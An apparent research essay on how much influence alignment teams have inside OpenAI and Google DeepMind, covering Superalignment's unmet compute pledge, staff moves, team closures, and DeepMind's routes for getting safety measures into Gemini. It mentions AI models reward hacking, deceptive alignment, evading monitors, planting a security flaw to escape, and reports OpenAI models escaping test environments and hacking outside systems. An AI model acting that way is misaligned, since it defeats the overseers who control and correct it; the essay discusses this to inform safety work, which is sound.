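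Commenters on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety jobs were what they claimed to be. One said he would be shocked if OpenAI pushed someone hired for alignment research into capabilities work against their will. Another, looking at an advertisement for an alignment researcher, gave a 55% chance that such a job had much to do with existential safety and a 25% chance that it did more good than harm. A third thought open coercion was unlikely but also unnecessary, because the line between safety and capabilities is often unclear and employees have many reasons to give their employer the benefit of the doubt. A friend of hers had joined OpenAI after careful thought and believed the work was good for alignment. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at the concerns they had dismissed while working there.

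## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

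They also invited people who had done well in machine learning but had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". A capabilities researcher with doubts could now join a prominent team under the company's chief scientist without changing employer. If any alignment team could draw capabilities staff into alignment work, this one should have.

### The plan and the pledge

The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale. Other AI systems would help judge work that was too hard for people to evaluate. The researchers would automate the search for problems in the system's behaviour and inner workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to find out whether their tests caught them.

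All this takes a lot of compute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described the strategy as turning compute into alignment. He also hoped that the research would improve decisions about releases. He worried about a model that is probably safe and would earn, say, a billion dollars a week. A few experts are still uneasy, so the company delays the release week after week while their tests stay inconclusive and the pressure to release grows. Leike thought the company could avoid this by getting very good at measuring how aligned a model is. If that worked, the team would influence executives mainly by giving them better evidence.

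The pledge was for a fixed amount of compute. Leike explained that it covered a fifth of what OpenAI could already use or had ordered. As the company bought more, the pledge's share of the total would shrink. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the compute was for the alignment problem, not necessarily for his team, since another team might scale up a promising method and use much of it. He was pretty confident he could get more if he had a good plan for using it.

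Some outsiders who worried about existential risk welcomed the pledge as a serious commitment. Others called it window-dressing, or pointed out that OpenAI now had a new reason to build more capable models, because automating alignment research would require them. Leike replied that models able to do machine-learning research were coming anyway, and that his team's job was to make them trustworthy enough to use. OpenAI gained credibility from the pledge immediately, while the team was still waiting for the compute.

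### Who moved into alignment

OpenAI named eight people who were joining the team from outside its existing alignment team: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Adrien Ecoffet, Harri Edwards, Pavel Izmailov and Nat McAleese. Leike said the whole team had about 20 people. He also said most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

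Baker, Burda, Ecoffet and Edwards look most like real transfers from capabilities to alignment. All four had done research at OpenAI on agents that learn to act in games and simulated worlds, which most people would call capabilities work. The other four were fairly recent hires, who added to alignment work without taking an established researcher away from capabilities. All eight had agreed to join before OpenAI published its invitation, so none of them joined because of it.

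Few of them stayed on the team for long. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April 2024, allegedly for leaking information to journalists. Burns and Burda had left the company by August. OpenAI credited three of the eight for work on o1, a model released later that year and trained to reason at length before it answers. McAleese was listed as a core contributor to the reasoning research, and Baker and Izmailov as contributors. Of the three, only Baker also appears in the separate credits for safety work, for attacking the model to find its weaknesses.

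Izmailov is the clearest example of a recruit who did not stay in alignment. According to Daily Maverick (2024), he had moved off the Superalignment team before OpenAI fired him. Gizmodo describes him as a member of the reasoning team who also spent time on safety.

The credits are weaker evidence about Baker and McAleese. They don't give dates or hours, and someone might help with a reasoning model for a few weeks and spend the rest of the year on alignment. It is also hard to say whether this work counts as alignment or capabilities. The Superalignment plan depended on a model good enough to do research, so a member of the team could sincerely regard better reasoning as progress towards alignment. A researcher could therefore easily return to capabilities work without deciding to.

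Two OpenAI co-founders, both far more senior than the eight, also moved towards alignment. Sutskever, who already spent half his time on safety, made superintelligence alignment his main research focus in 2023. But he stopped directing the team that November, about four months after the announcement, for reasons related more to the company's board than to research. OpenAI also lists him as a foundational contributor to o1's reasoning research, so not all his recent work had been on alignment.

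The other was John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT. After Leike resigned in May 2024, Schulman became the scientific lead for OpenAI's alignment work. In August he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024). His choice shows that someone who has built a very successful product can come to want to work on alignment. OpenAI's alignment staff may have helped to persuade him, since he had worked near them for years, though he didn't say so. But he led their work for less than three months, and about six months after joining Anthropic he left for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

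By a generous count, four researchers and two co-founders moved towards alignment in about a year, at a company that had about 770 employees in late 2023. Three of the six had left OpenAI by September 2024. People did switch, but there is no sign that their moves slowed OpenAI's capabilities work.

### Who moved the other way

The largest shift of work out of OpenAI's alignment team happened before Superalignment existed. Leike told AXRP that the 2022 team had two halves, one working on OpenAI's best current models, especially GPT-4, and the other on problems that future models would bring. After ChatGPT's success, the work on current models spread to many other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The work on future models became Superalignment. This may explain why the Superalignment team of July 2023, though much more ambitious, was smaller than the alignment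 team Jacob Hilton had described a year earlier.

This work could count for or against alignment teams. A defender could say that a small group had got hundreds of product staff to do alignment, while a critic could say that half of the group's subject had become product development. The work made ChatGPT more useful and better behaved, and Leike thought it important, but he didn't expect its methods to control systems smarter than their human judges.

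In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks, and gave him a job on AI reasoning, CNBC reported in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, carried by NBC Connecticut. Sam Altman said Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and the company said he would have a bigger role in research, according to Reuters (2024). Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over his team.

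OpenAI later credited Madry for leadership on both the reasoning research and the safety work for o1, so he still did some safety work. He might also have done some good by bringing a safety leader's habits to an important capabilities project. But a former senior employee told a journalist that for a time Madry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. If that is right, the company reassigned the safety leader with the most influence. By April 2025 Candela had also stepped down and was working as what he called an intern on a team that applied AI to healthcare.

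Nobody seems to have published a full count of transfers for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the evidence consists mostly of names that reached the press. The press notices famous people and people who fall out with their employer. It would miss an engineer who quietly asked to join an alignment team and stayed for years, or an alignment researcher who went to work on a product. The case for transfers may be better than these examples suggest, but showing this would require numbers that only the companies have.

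### How the team ended

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted taking part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. His departure became official in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them.

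Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work supported him. They told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every three months. Researchers could ask for more compute between budgets, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati and others helped make the decisions. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger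 one, but it could not pursue its more ambitious ideas.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team. It might have meant a fifth of the 2023 amount in each of the four years, a twentieth in each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It could have argued that, under the last reading, it still had until 2027 to deliver, or repeated Leike's point that the compute was for the problem and not just for his team. Neither argument would explain why it kept turning down smaller requests for compute from the team it had called its main bet on the problem.

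Five sources said the trouble got worse after Altman's return, while one said it had been there from the start. Several thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. If so, the team's influence depended on one person, who lost that capital in a fight over who should run the company. An alignment team with only one powerful supporter is in a weak position, even if that supporter is very senior.

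Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They wanted to rely more on testing the models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. That May, Fortune reported that OpenAI had folded the remaining members into its other research. The company could say that the work continued, but it no longer had a team dedicated to it.

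More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described it as "people sort of individually giving up". His count was informal, and he was a critic who no longer worked there. It covered several teams, and it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety rather than the safety of current products. Still, the departures of Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Burns, Burda and at least half a dozen others are public, so he can't have been far wrong about the scale.

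Kokotajlo also supported part of the company's account, saying that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI gave Goldman only a general statement, which said that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

### The teams that closed later

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. The team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared to develop, deploy and govern much more capable AI, but didn't work on aligning models. Some members, who did economic research, went to work for the company's chief economist. OpenAI spread the others among several teams, and some of the projects moved to a new group called Mission Alignment.

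Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He left mainly because he wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. He also said he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they should do. One reader took this to mean OpenAI's leaders had not been listening, since there would surely be more to advise them about. It could equally mean he had less to add after six years.

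Mission Alignment had a misleading name. OpenAI set it up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Much of its job was to explain that mission to the public and to OpenAI's employees, which is closer to running internal workshops than to alignment research. Infobae's *OpenAI disuelve el equipo que velaba por la seguridad de sus sistemas* (2026), however, says the team developed ways to make AI follow human intentions, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be Superalignment's successor. The team had seven members and no known research programme of that kind, so it was a limited successor.

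OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved all seven members to other teams. Panda (2026) reports in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that the company called this a "routine reorganisation". OpenAI said the members would do related work but gave no details. Achiam became chief futurist, a job studying how the world would change in response to AI, and resigned that July.

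The same month, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The technology site TNW counted the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a head of research. In August, the company was reported to have also divided the preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It said that the people responsible for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

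Of these closures, only Superalignment's fits well with the common account of OpenAI repeatedly dismantling alignment research. AGI Readiness gave advice, Mission Alignment mostly worked on communication, and preparedness measured what models could do. But each team gave some people a reason to think about the company's largest risks that didn't depend on the next product. After each reorganisation, those people had to find time for this in a team with other priorities. By the summer of 2026, the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were also undergoing a messy reorganisation, according to Wired reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). This came just as those models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems.

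### Together or spread out

There is a respectable case for what OpenAI did. The people who train a model make hundreds of small decisions that a separate team never sees, but that a safety researcher working beside them can influence. A separate team may also let everyone else treat safety as somebody else's job. One defender of the change pointed to the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In both cases, safety staff had raised the problem beforehand and managers had ignored them. Altman and Brockman seemed to mean something similar when they called for "harmony of safety and capabilities".

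OpenAI's history gives this some support. Feedback training reached hundreds of millions of users after it moved out of the alignment team, because far more people were working on it. Leike told AXRP that one reason to work inside OpenAI was that it was easier to work with other teams and learn whether a method was useful for the next model.

The shuttle example also counts against the argument. Managers who ignore a whole safety team can ignore one safety researcher in each product team at least as easily, and objecting is riskier for a researcher who now answers to a manager with a launch date. Kokotajlo thought that which views count as reasonable at a company depends on what most people there believe and have an incentive to believe. Somebody who worries about extinction is more likely to keep worrying among ten colleagues who share the concern than alone in a group trying to ship a product,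 so spreading people out probably makes value drift worse.

Spreading staff across other teams also works better for fixing faults in today's models than for studying faults that models do not yet have, which was Superalignment's purpose. Product teams want current faults fixed too, but none of them needs research on future faults this quarter, so that research will usually lose to something urgent. Superalignment could not get enough compute even as a separate team with a public pledge behind it, and its members would hardly have gotten more by asking individually.

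It is probably best for a company to put safety researchers in every product team and also keep a separate group that works on future systems, as several critics of the closure said. OpenAI in 2023 looked something like this, with practical alignment work spread across the company and Superalignment separate. The argument for spreading researchers out is a good one, but it isn't a reason to close the separate group.

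### What the departures show

People probably left the team because they had lost arguments inside OpenAI. Leike said that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and could not get what his team needed, and the reporting on compute supports his account. The team had some influence earlier, since OpenAI made its compute pledge voluntarily, but what the team got was mostly the announcement rather than the compute.

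It is harder to judge how far this failure generalizes to other alignment teams. Sutskever's part in firing Altman would have damaged his standing in any company, whatever he worked on. If he had voted the other way, he might have continued to win compute for the team. But if the compute shortage had existed from the beginning, as one source said, even his support as chief scientist had not been enough.

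Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, where they could continue alignment research but no longer had influence inside OpenAI. Leaving may still have been worthwhile, because a researcher who can't get compute gives up little by leaving, and a discovery at Anthropic can help other companies if Anthropic publishes it. Buck Shlegeris's advice to stay where safety staff are scarce supports staying at OpenAI, which had fewer of them each month. The moves also strengthened a competitor, which lowers existential risk only if Anthropic is enough more careful than OpenAI to make up for a faster race.

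Leaving also allowed people to put pressure on OpenAI from outside, and one fairly clear example is the change to its exit agreements. For years OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported the terms, and Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that the company was changing its paperwork. The policy dated from 2019 at the latest, so it had lasted about five years in a company full of people who cared about safety, but OpenAI dropped it within days of the terms becoming public.

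The other change that month is harder to attribute. Shortly after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board. The timing suggests that the committee was a response to the criticism. But OpenAI was also starting to train its next frontier model, a natural time for a review anyway, and Altman sat on the committee at first.

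Public criticism also discourages other worried people from joining. This matters mainly if OpenAI's leaders can be persuaded, because then the people who stay away might have changed the company's decisions. Brundage seems to have wanted to avoid this. In his resignation message, he told colleagues that OpenAI still needed employees who cared about its mission, and that people usually overestimate how much speaking up will hurt them. Kokotajlo, who had given up on the leadership, told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and did not regret joining. His only regret was not leaving before the board fired Altman.

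## Google DeepMind's AGI safety team

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team has attracted much less attention than Superalignment did, and it works inside a far larger company. Its head, Rohin Shah, has worked on AI safety since 2017. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him on 4 December 2025 and published the interview in 2026. Shah, giving his own opinions rather than the company's, explained how a safety measure gets into Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

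Shah thinks it plausible that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals. He doesn't expect this to happen by default, but he thinks the risk justifies a lot of work. He said his team mostly knows what it needs to do and has more trouble getting it done. In 2023, he had said in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* that knowing how to align a model isn't enough unless a company's managers pick the right methods and know how to apply them.

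### Who has to agree

Shah's team could not veto the training or release of a future AGI. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the team's role is advisory and that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule its recommendations. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. She started as head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini, the stage at which developers take a model that has learned from a great deal of text and train it to behave as they want. If Dragan agrees with him, she recommends to her superiors that Google not launch the model.

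Shah's warning therefore has to convince Dragan first. Executives are likely to listen if she says the model isn't ready, because she is responsible for it, but her job also gives her a strong interest in launching it. OpenAI similarly moved Aleksander Madry from preparedness to reasoning research, and may have lost its most powerful safety advocate as a result. Dragan's move looks less damaging because the head of the safety team still reports to her.

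Shah also objected to the question because he thinks it treats the safety team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the information they need to decide well. Neel Nanda, who reports to Shah and runs the DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, described a similar approach in his own interview with 80,000 Hours. Nanda thinks a safety researcher can have a lot of influence as a trusted technical adviser, but that the adviser has to call out scaremongering, or executives will have stopped listening by the time something worrying happens.

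Nanda called Shah very influential in making DeepMind safer, largely by this method. But he was praising his own manager, and he didn't name a decision that Shah had changed. The method is also risky because an adviser who depends on executives' trust has a reason to save it for a more important occasion, and may keep doing so indefinitely.

Most of what the team wants is too small to reach Pichai. Nanda said that no organisation of more than about a thousand people can work as one mind with one goal, though outsiders often imagine big companies that way. Executives delegate decisions, and various people protect what they are responsible for, such as speed or cost. When they disagree, the decision goes to somebody more senior. A researcher with a safety technique has to find out which of these people it affects and satisfy each of them.

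### What it takes to change Gemini

Google has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how Gemini behaves, and run it on a single system. Shah estimated that the model has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, answering quickly, speaking many languages and behaving safely. A change meant to improve one can damage another that nobody was thinking about. He said DeepMind does care about safety, but can make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to treat the company as if it were apathetic, and so to explain exactly what it should do and why the change won't make anything else worse.

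Nanda listed four things that decision-makers want to know about a technique: whether it solves a problem they care about, how it affects the model's performance, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to add to the existing system. He thinks academic researchers often neglect the side effects. If a model receives a billion requests a day and a monitor meant to catch cybercriminals wrongly blocks one in a thousand, a million legitimate requests would be refused every day. A paper could report that the monitor caught nearly every criminal without mentioning those refusals.

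The last of the four explains why some techniques that look easy to add never reach a product. Anthropic made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up the model's internal representation of the bridge. Nanda imagined doing the same at Google with the concept of being ethical. This would add very little computation, but engineers would have to interrupt a highly optimised calculation in code that many other teams use. Each of those teams would have to check that the change didn't break its own work, and some would resist just because it might. A monitor that only reads the model's finished text is much easier to add.

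Shah's list of easier measures includes monitors, tests, metrics and new training data. He would probably think a dataset worth trying if somebody showed that it clearly improved behaviour on a real problem and did no harm on three other metrics it might plausibly have hurt. The team would still have to drop it if it made the model worse at something unrelated. When a safety problem appears after release, Google mostly adjusts filters outside the model because changing the weights is so difficult, but filters can't fix every problem.

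Sometimes the company doesn't want a problem solved yet. Researchers used to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards, and conclude that companies were bad at alignment. Shah said DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks at that point, because its models weren't capable enough for it to worry much about misuse. By late 2025 its models were capable enough, and the company wanted all the help it could get in stopping jailbreaks.

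These obstacles have changed the kind of person the team needs. Over the previous year or two, Shah had come to want more people who would implement the obvious measure and fewer who would look for the ideal one and write a paper about it. Nanda said that a few senior people deal with the rest of DeepMind, while most of the team supports them by testing techniques, making them more efficient and writing the code. Busy engineers find it easier to accept finished code than to promise to write it. Junior researchers can therefore contribute to the team's influence without having to persuade executives.

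### Whether Google would have done it anyway

Nanda emphasizes common ground between safety and commercial goals. If another team wants a monitor for commercial reasons, that team will help build it, and the safety team can later ask for a small addition instead of a whole new system. His example is a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Google might want one to catch reward hacking, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product. The safety team could later extend the same monitor to detect signs that a model was working against the company.

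This is sensible advice, but it makes the team's counterfactual effect harder to identify. A safety team can most easily win support for measures that also improve the product, and those are the measures Google would be most likely to adopt even without a safety team. These measures also add to the risk from faster AI progress. Nanda accepts that good safety work usually makes models more useful, and thinks people should ask whether the work helps safety more than it helps capabilities.

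He doesn't think commercial pressure would produce the same work. He used to assume that a company would already be pursuing any profitable idea and wouldn't allow an unprofitable one. Working at DeepMind changed his mind. Its staff are busy, few people are responsible for finding missed opportunities across the whole company, and machine-learning researchers tend to fix immediate problems. Many safety measures that nobody opposes would still take years, or never happen, without a safety team pushing for them.

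When a problem becomes urgent, Nanda said, developers usually add training examples of the behaviour they want, which often works. He expects this to fail for deception, because a model might learn only to hide what it is doing, and he wants other methods to be ready before they are urgently needed. So the team's main effect may be to make fixes better and have them ready sooner, even if Google would have fixed the problem anyway. This effect is plausible and could matter a great deal for existential risk, but it will be visible only when a serious problem arises and a prepared solution works better than an improvised one.

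The best example of a wider effect is DeepMind's adoption of AI control. Shah said his team had always planned to monitor its models, but that Redwood Research's work had strongly influenced how he thinks about testing such monitoring. He wants each AI agent to have its own identity, so that it doesn't inherit all the permissions of the employee who started it. The agent would have to request and justify each permission it needs, and a monitor would report suspicious behaviour to a person. In late 2025, DeepMind's security team was spending its own budget to hire engineers for this work, so the idea had spread beyond the people who were already worried. Without the safety team, Google's security staff might eventually have thought of restricting AI agents, but they probably wouldn't have used Redwood's methods for testing whether the restrictions work against a model that is trying to evade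 them.

The team has also influenced what the company says. In 2025, about 30 staff members, with Shah as first author, set out DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which AXRP discussed in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). They wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that the company should treat an AI system it isn't sure of as a potentially hostile insider. Shah said the team looks ahead between three months and five years, depending on the problem. If it found that DeepMind wasn't ready, the options would include slowing down, pausing development or going to governments. But Shah corrected Wiblin when he called these plans commitments.

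### How far the team can delay a launch

Launch schedules matter a lot at Google, and Shah said his team can ask for more time to run tests, but only within limits. He thinks tying safety tests to a launch mostly encourages people to make the tests quick. He would rather test regularly and leave a safety margin. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, Google might set its alarm at 60. If last month's model scored 45 and new versions usually gain about five points, the next one could launch without waiting for a new result.

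This works as long as no version improves by more than the margin. Shah thinks abilities grow smoothly enough for that, but that a model's inclination to misbehave may not, because a small change in post-training can alter it a lot. DeepMind tests every model before launch for present-day harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or inciting violence, and he said it won't launch a model that does badly enough on these tests. He gave no example of his team delaying or stopping a launch because of catastrophic risk.

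He also thinks that a misaligned model is more dangerous inside the company, where it has more permissions, than in the hands of the public. If he is right, advice given just before a public release comes too late for the risk that most concerns his team. The team's advice on internal use matters more, and the work on control applies to that use. Shah said that catching a model planting a security flaw in order to escape would change his mind, and many other people's, about the danger, but he wasn't sure it would ever happen. He said this some months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments.

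In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google names levels of dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards, and sets early warnings below them. Nanda likes such frameworks because they create "managed crises". Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the early warning for helping people with cyberattacks, which he said produced a lot of energy and interest in developing safeguards before a model reached the dangerous level. The framework also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

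This is probably the clearest case of the team's kind of work changing what other people at Google do. A test produced a result, and colleagues then treated the problem as theirs, as the argument from influence requires. But Google had other reasons to worry about this risk, since no company wants criminals to use its product for hacking. A warning about deceptive alignment would be a harder test of influence, because the safeguards might be expensive and no customer would be asking for them.

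The framework is not binding. Critics called the first version weak and noticed that it never used the word "commit". Shah defended the omission, arguing that research changes too fast for fixed promises and that a company can abandon them anyway. He trusts Google's statements more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI because Google is cautious about what it says it will do. After he gave the interview, Anthropic mostly dropped the language of commitment from its own policy, which supports his point that companies can abandon promises. But without a commitment from Google, Shah's team has no promise to hold its leaders to if they lose interest in the framework.

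Outsiders have trouble judging how well the process works. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that its safety report left out important results and that the standard for a dangerous model seemed to rise whenever the models improved. One complaint was about a hacking test that had helped Google conclude the model was below the dangerous level, but for which Google had published no scores. Shah replied that the test was good enough to make the decision but still changing too much to publish, and that tests improve as people learn what to look for. He conceded that such improvements are hard to tell apart from moving the goalposts.

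He would like independent auditors to examine the evidence, since a score of 10 out of 12 means little to someone who can't see the questions. He refuses to spend effort on measures meant mainly to show outsiders that DeepMind cares, which saves a small team's time and avoids one form of safetywashing. But until there are such auditors, people outside Google have to take his word that the private evidence is better than the published evidence.

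### Persuading colleagues

DeepMind used to survey its researchers about existential risk and other safety questions, and one question asked what had changed their minds. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, everybody named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4.

This is evidence against the idea that alignment researchers persuade their colleagues through informal conversation, and Shah has no obvious reason to understate his own team's persuasiveness. But the survey doesn't rule out some effect. GPT-4 impressed nearly everyone in the field, and only some of them concluded that safety mattered more. A researcher who had spent years hearing a colleague explain what a more capable model might do could have been quicker to reach that conclusion, and would still have answered "GPT-4". Shah didn't say how many people responded or whether any of them worked near his team.

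If researchers respond mainly to what they see models do, as the same result suggests, internal workshops that present arguments for taking existential risk seriously will probably change few minds. Workshops are more likely to change minds if they demonstrate a new model ability or show employees a record of their own company's model trying to deceive someone. Shah's monitors could supply such records.

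Workshops can also teach skills to people who are already convinced, and the survey gives no evidence against that. Nanda's mentoring gives some idea of what training can achieve. Over four years he supervised about 50 junior researchers, many through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers. Wiblin thought seven of the 50 now did important work at frontier AI companies, with several others in government or regulatory jobs. One of them, Arthur Conmy, runs a DeepMind team that tries to get interpretability tools into products. These people had chosen to work on alignment and received months of individual attention, so an afternoon's seminar for product engineers would surely do less.

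To find out whether an internal course works, a company could offer it to a random half of its product teams, count how often each half asked for a safety test or reported odd behaviour by a model, and offer the course to the other half six months later. Any large company that already runs experiments on its users could do this cheaply. Without such a comparison, workshops add little to the case for internal influence, because the people who attend voluntarily were probably already interested.

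### Ten people in a careless company

DeepMind's leaders accept that AI could be dangerous, and the company had a safety team well before Shah joined. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* describes a company much less sympathetic to such concerns, where ten worried employees have to rely on measures that barely burden their colleagues. Shah objected in a comment, based on his experience at Google, that almost no useful measure imposes so little on colleagues.

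Shlegeris had imagined something like a start-up, where employees can often build what they want without asking permission. He favours control techniques because most of their complicated parts can stay within one team. A commenter defending Shlegeris's view told Shah that he was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Another commenter agreed with Shah, saying that engineers treat a system that barely works as finished and won't risk breaking it without a good reason.

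Shah's later list of fairly easy measures includes monitors and datasets, which are the sort of thing Shlegeris had in mind. Even these require somebody outside the safety team to accept a change or supply information, so the list is less of a retreat than it might look. Shah thought the ten could combine his one exception, checking records of internal use afterwards, with analysis that the careless company wanted for itself. Nanda likewise recommends looking for common ground at DeepMind.

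Shlegeris and Shah also disagreed about computing power. Ten people are 1% of 1,000 researchers, so 1% of the compute is a natural starting point. Shlegeris raised this to 3% because some of what the ten wanted, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to give advice, would appeal to other people. Shah lowered it to about 0.3%. He reasoned that safety teams use less compute than capabilities teams, and that the company would value the ten's work less, since otherwise other researchers would already be doing it.

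Another commenter thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. That would be true if OpenAI had spread its pledge evenly over four years and total compute doubled every year. The team would then have received 5% of the company's 2023 compute each year, while 3% of the 2025 total would equal 12% of the 2023 amount. A careless company would hardly give ten unpopular employees more than twice what OpenAI promised its most prominent alignment team and failed to deliver, so Shah's figure is easier to believe.

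Who the ten people are matters as much as their budget. One critic thought that a carefully chosen group might achieve something but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. A defender agreed that some of them would need more drive and political skill than is typical in AI safety. According to Wiblin, Beth Barnes, who leads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks that many technical people join the large companies hoping to influence management, but that this takes different skills from research, which is how they spend most of their time. Nanda saw some truth in this but said that most of them can support the few who are good at influencing management.

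Shah thought the ten might never learn what was going on even if nobody tried to hide it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless somebody works to improve it. He already counted pestering colleagues for information as part of the work that every safety measure requires. The commenter who had warned about companies keeping their divisions separate also worried that the company might stop hiring people who cared about misalignment because they caused trouble, or that it might use AI to do most of the work and leave the important decisions to a small, secretive group. Being easy to work with would not help an alignment team prevent either.

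One commenter on the essay asked whether fewer people should quit in protest, if ten people inside a company are much better than none. Shlegeris said that most of the former employees he had spoken to had left because they found their jobs very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, not in protest. He added that most never criticised their former employers directly. Another commenter counted about six people who had used their departure from OpenAI to criticise its attitude to risk. A third thought that few had left in protest, and that those few had seen no workable way to stay.

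Someone who shared much of Shlegeris's outlook disagreed with that last claim. He thought staying could work for a person willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on getting safety measures built. A former OpenAI employee had left partly because he distrusted its leadership, but not because of particular safety policies. If the policies had been the reason, he said, he would have found out what security measures OpenAI had and objected to specific ones before leaving.

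One reader took the departures as evidence, because the people who left knew more about their companies than Shlegeris did and had concluded that they couldn't do much good there. This is fair evidence about people who hoped to change their leaders' priorities or needed a lot of compute for research, but weaker evidence about the modest job Shlegeris describes, which few of those who left seem to have wanted. Someone who is content to check records for signs of a misbehaving model can do it under leaders they don't trust, as long as those leaders give them access.

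### DeepMind or Anthropic

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that alignment researchers may be choosing the wrong employer if safety staff do more good where they are scarce. He thought it plausible that DeepMind would build the most intelligent models, because it has many talented people and Google owns a lot of computing power. Anthropic rents its computers, and could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon decided to compete with it and stopped renting to it. Xu also thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work, which would draw people there whether or not they could do the most good there.

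Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. Willison (2025) reports that he left partly because he was frustrated by how hard it was to publish his research after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. This supports Xu's view that researchers find Anthropic more comfortable. It also suggests they have a better reason than comfort to prefer it, since publishing may be easier there and safety research helps other companies only if they can read it.

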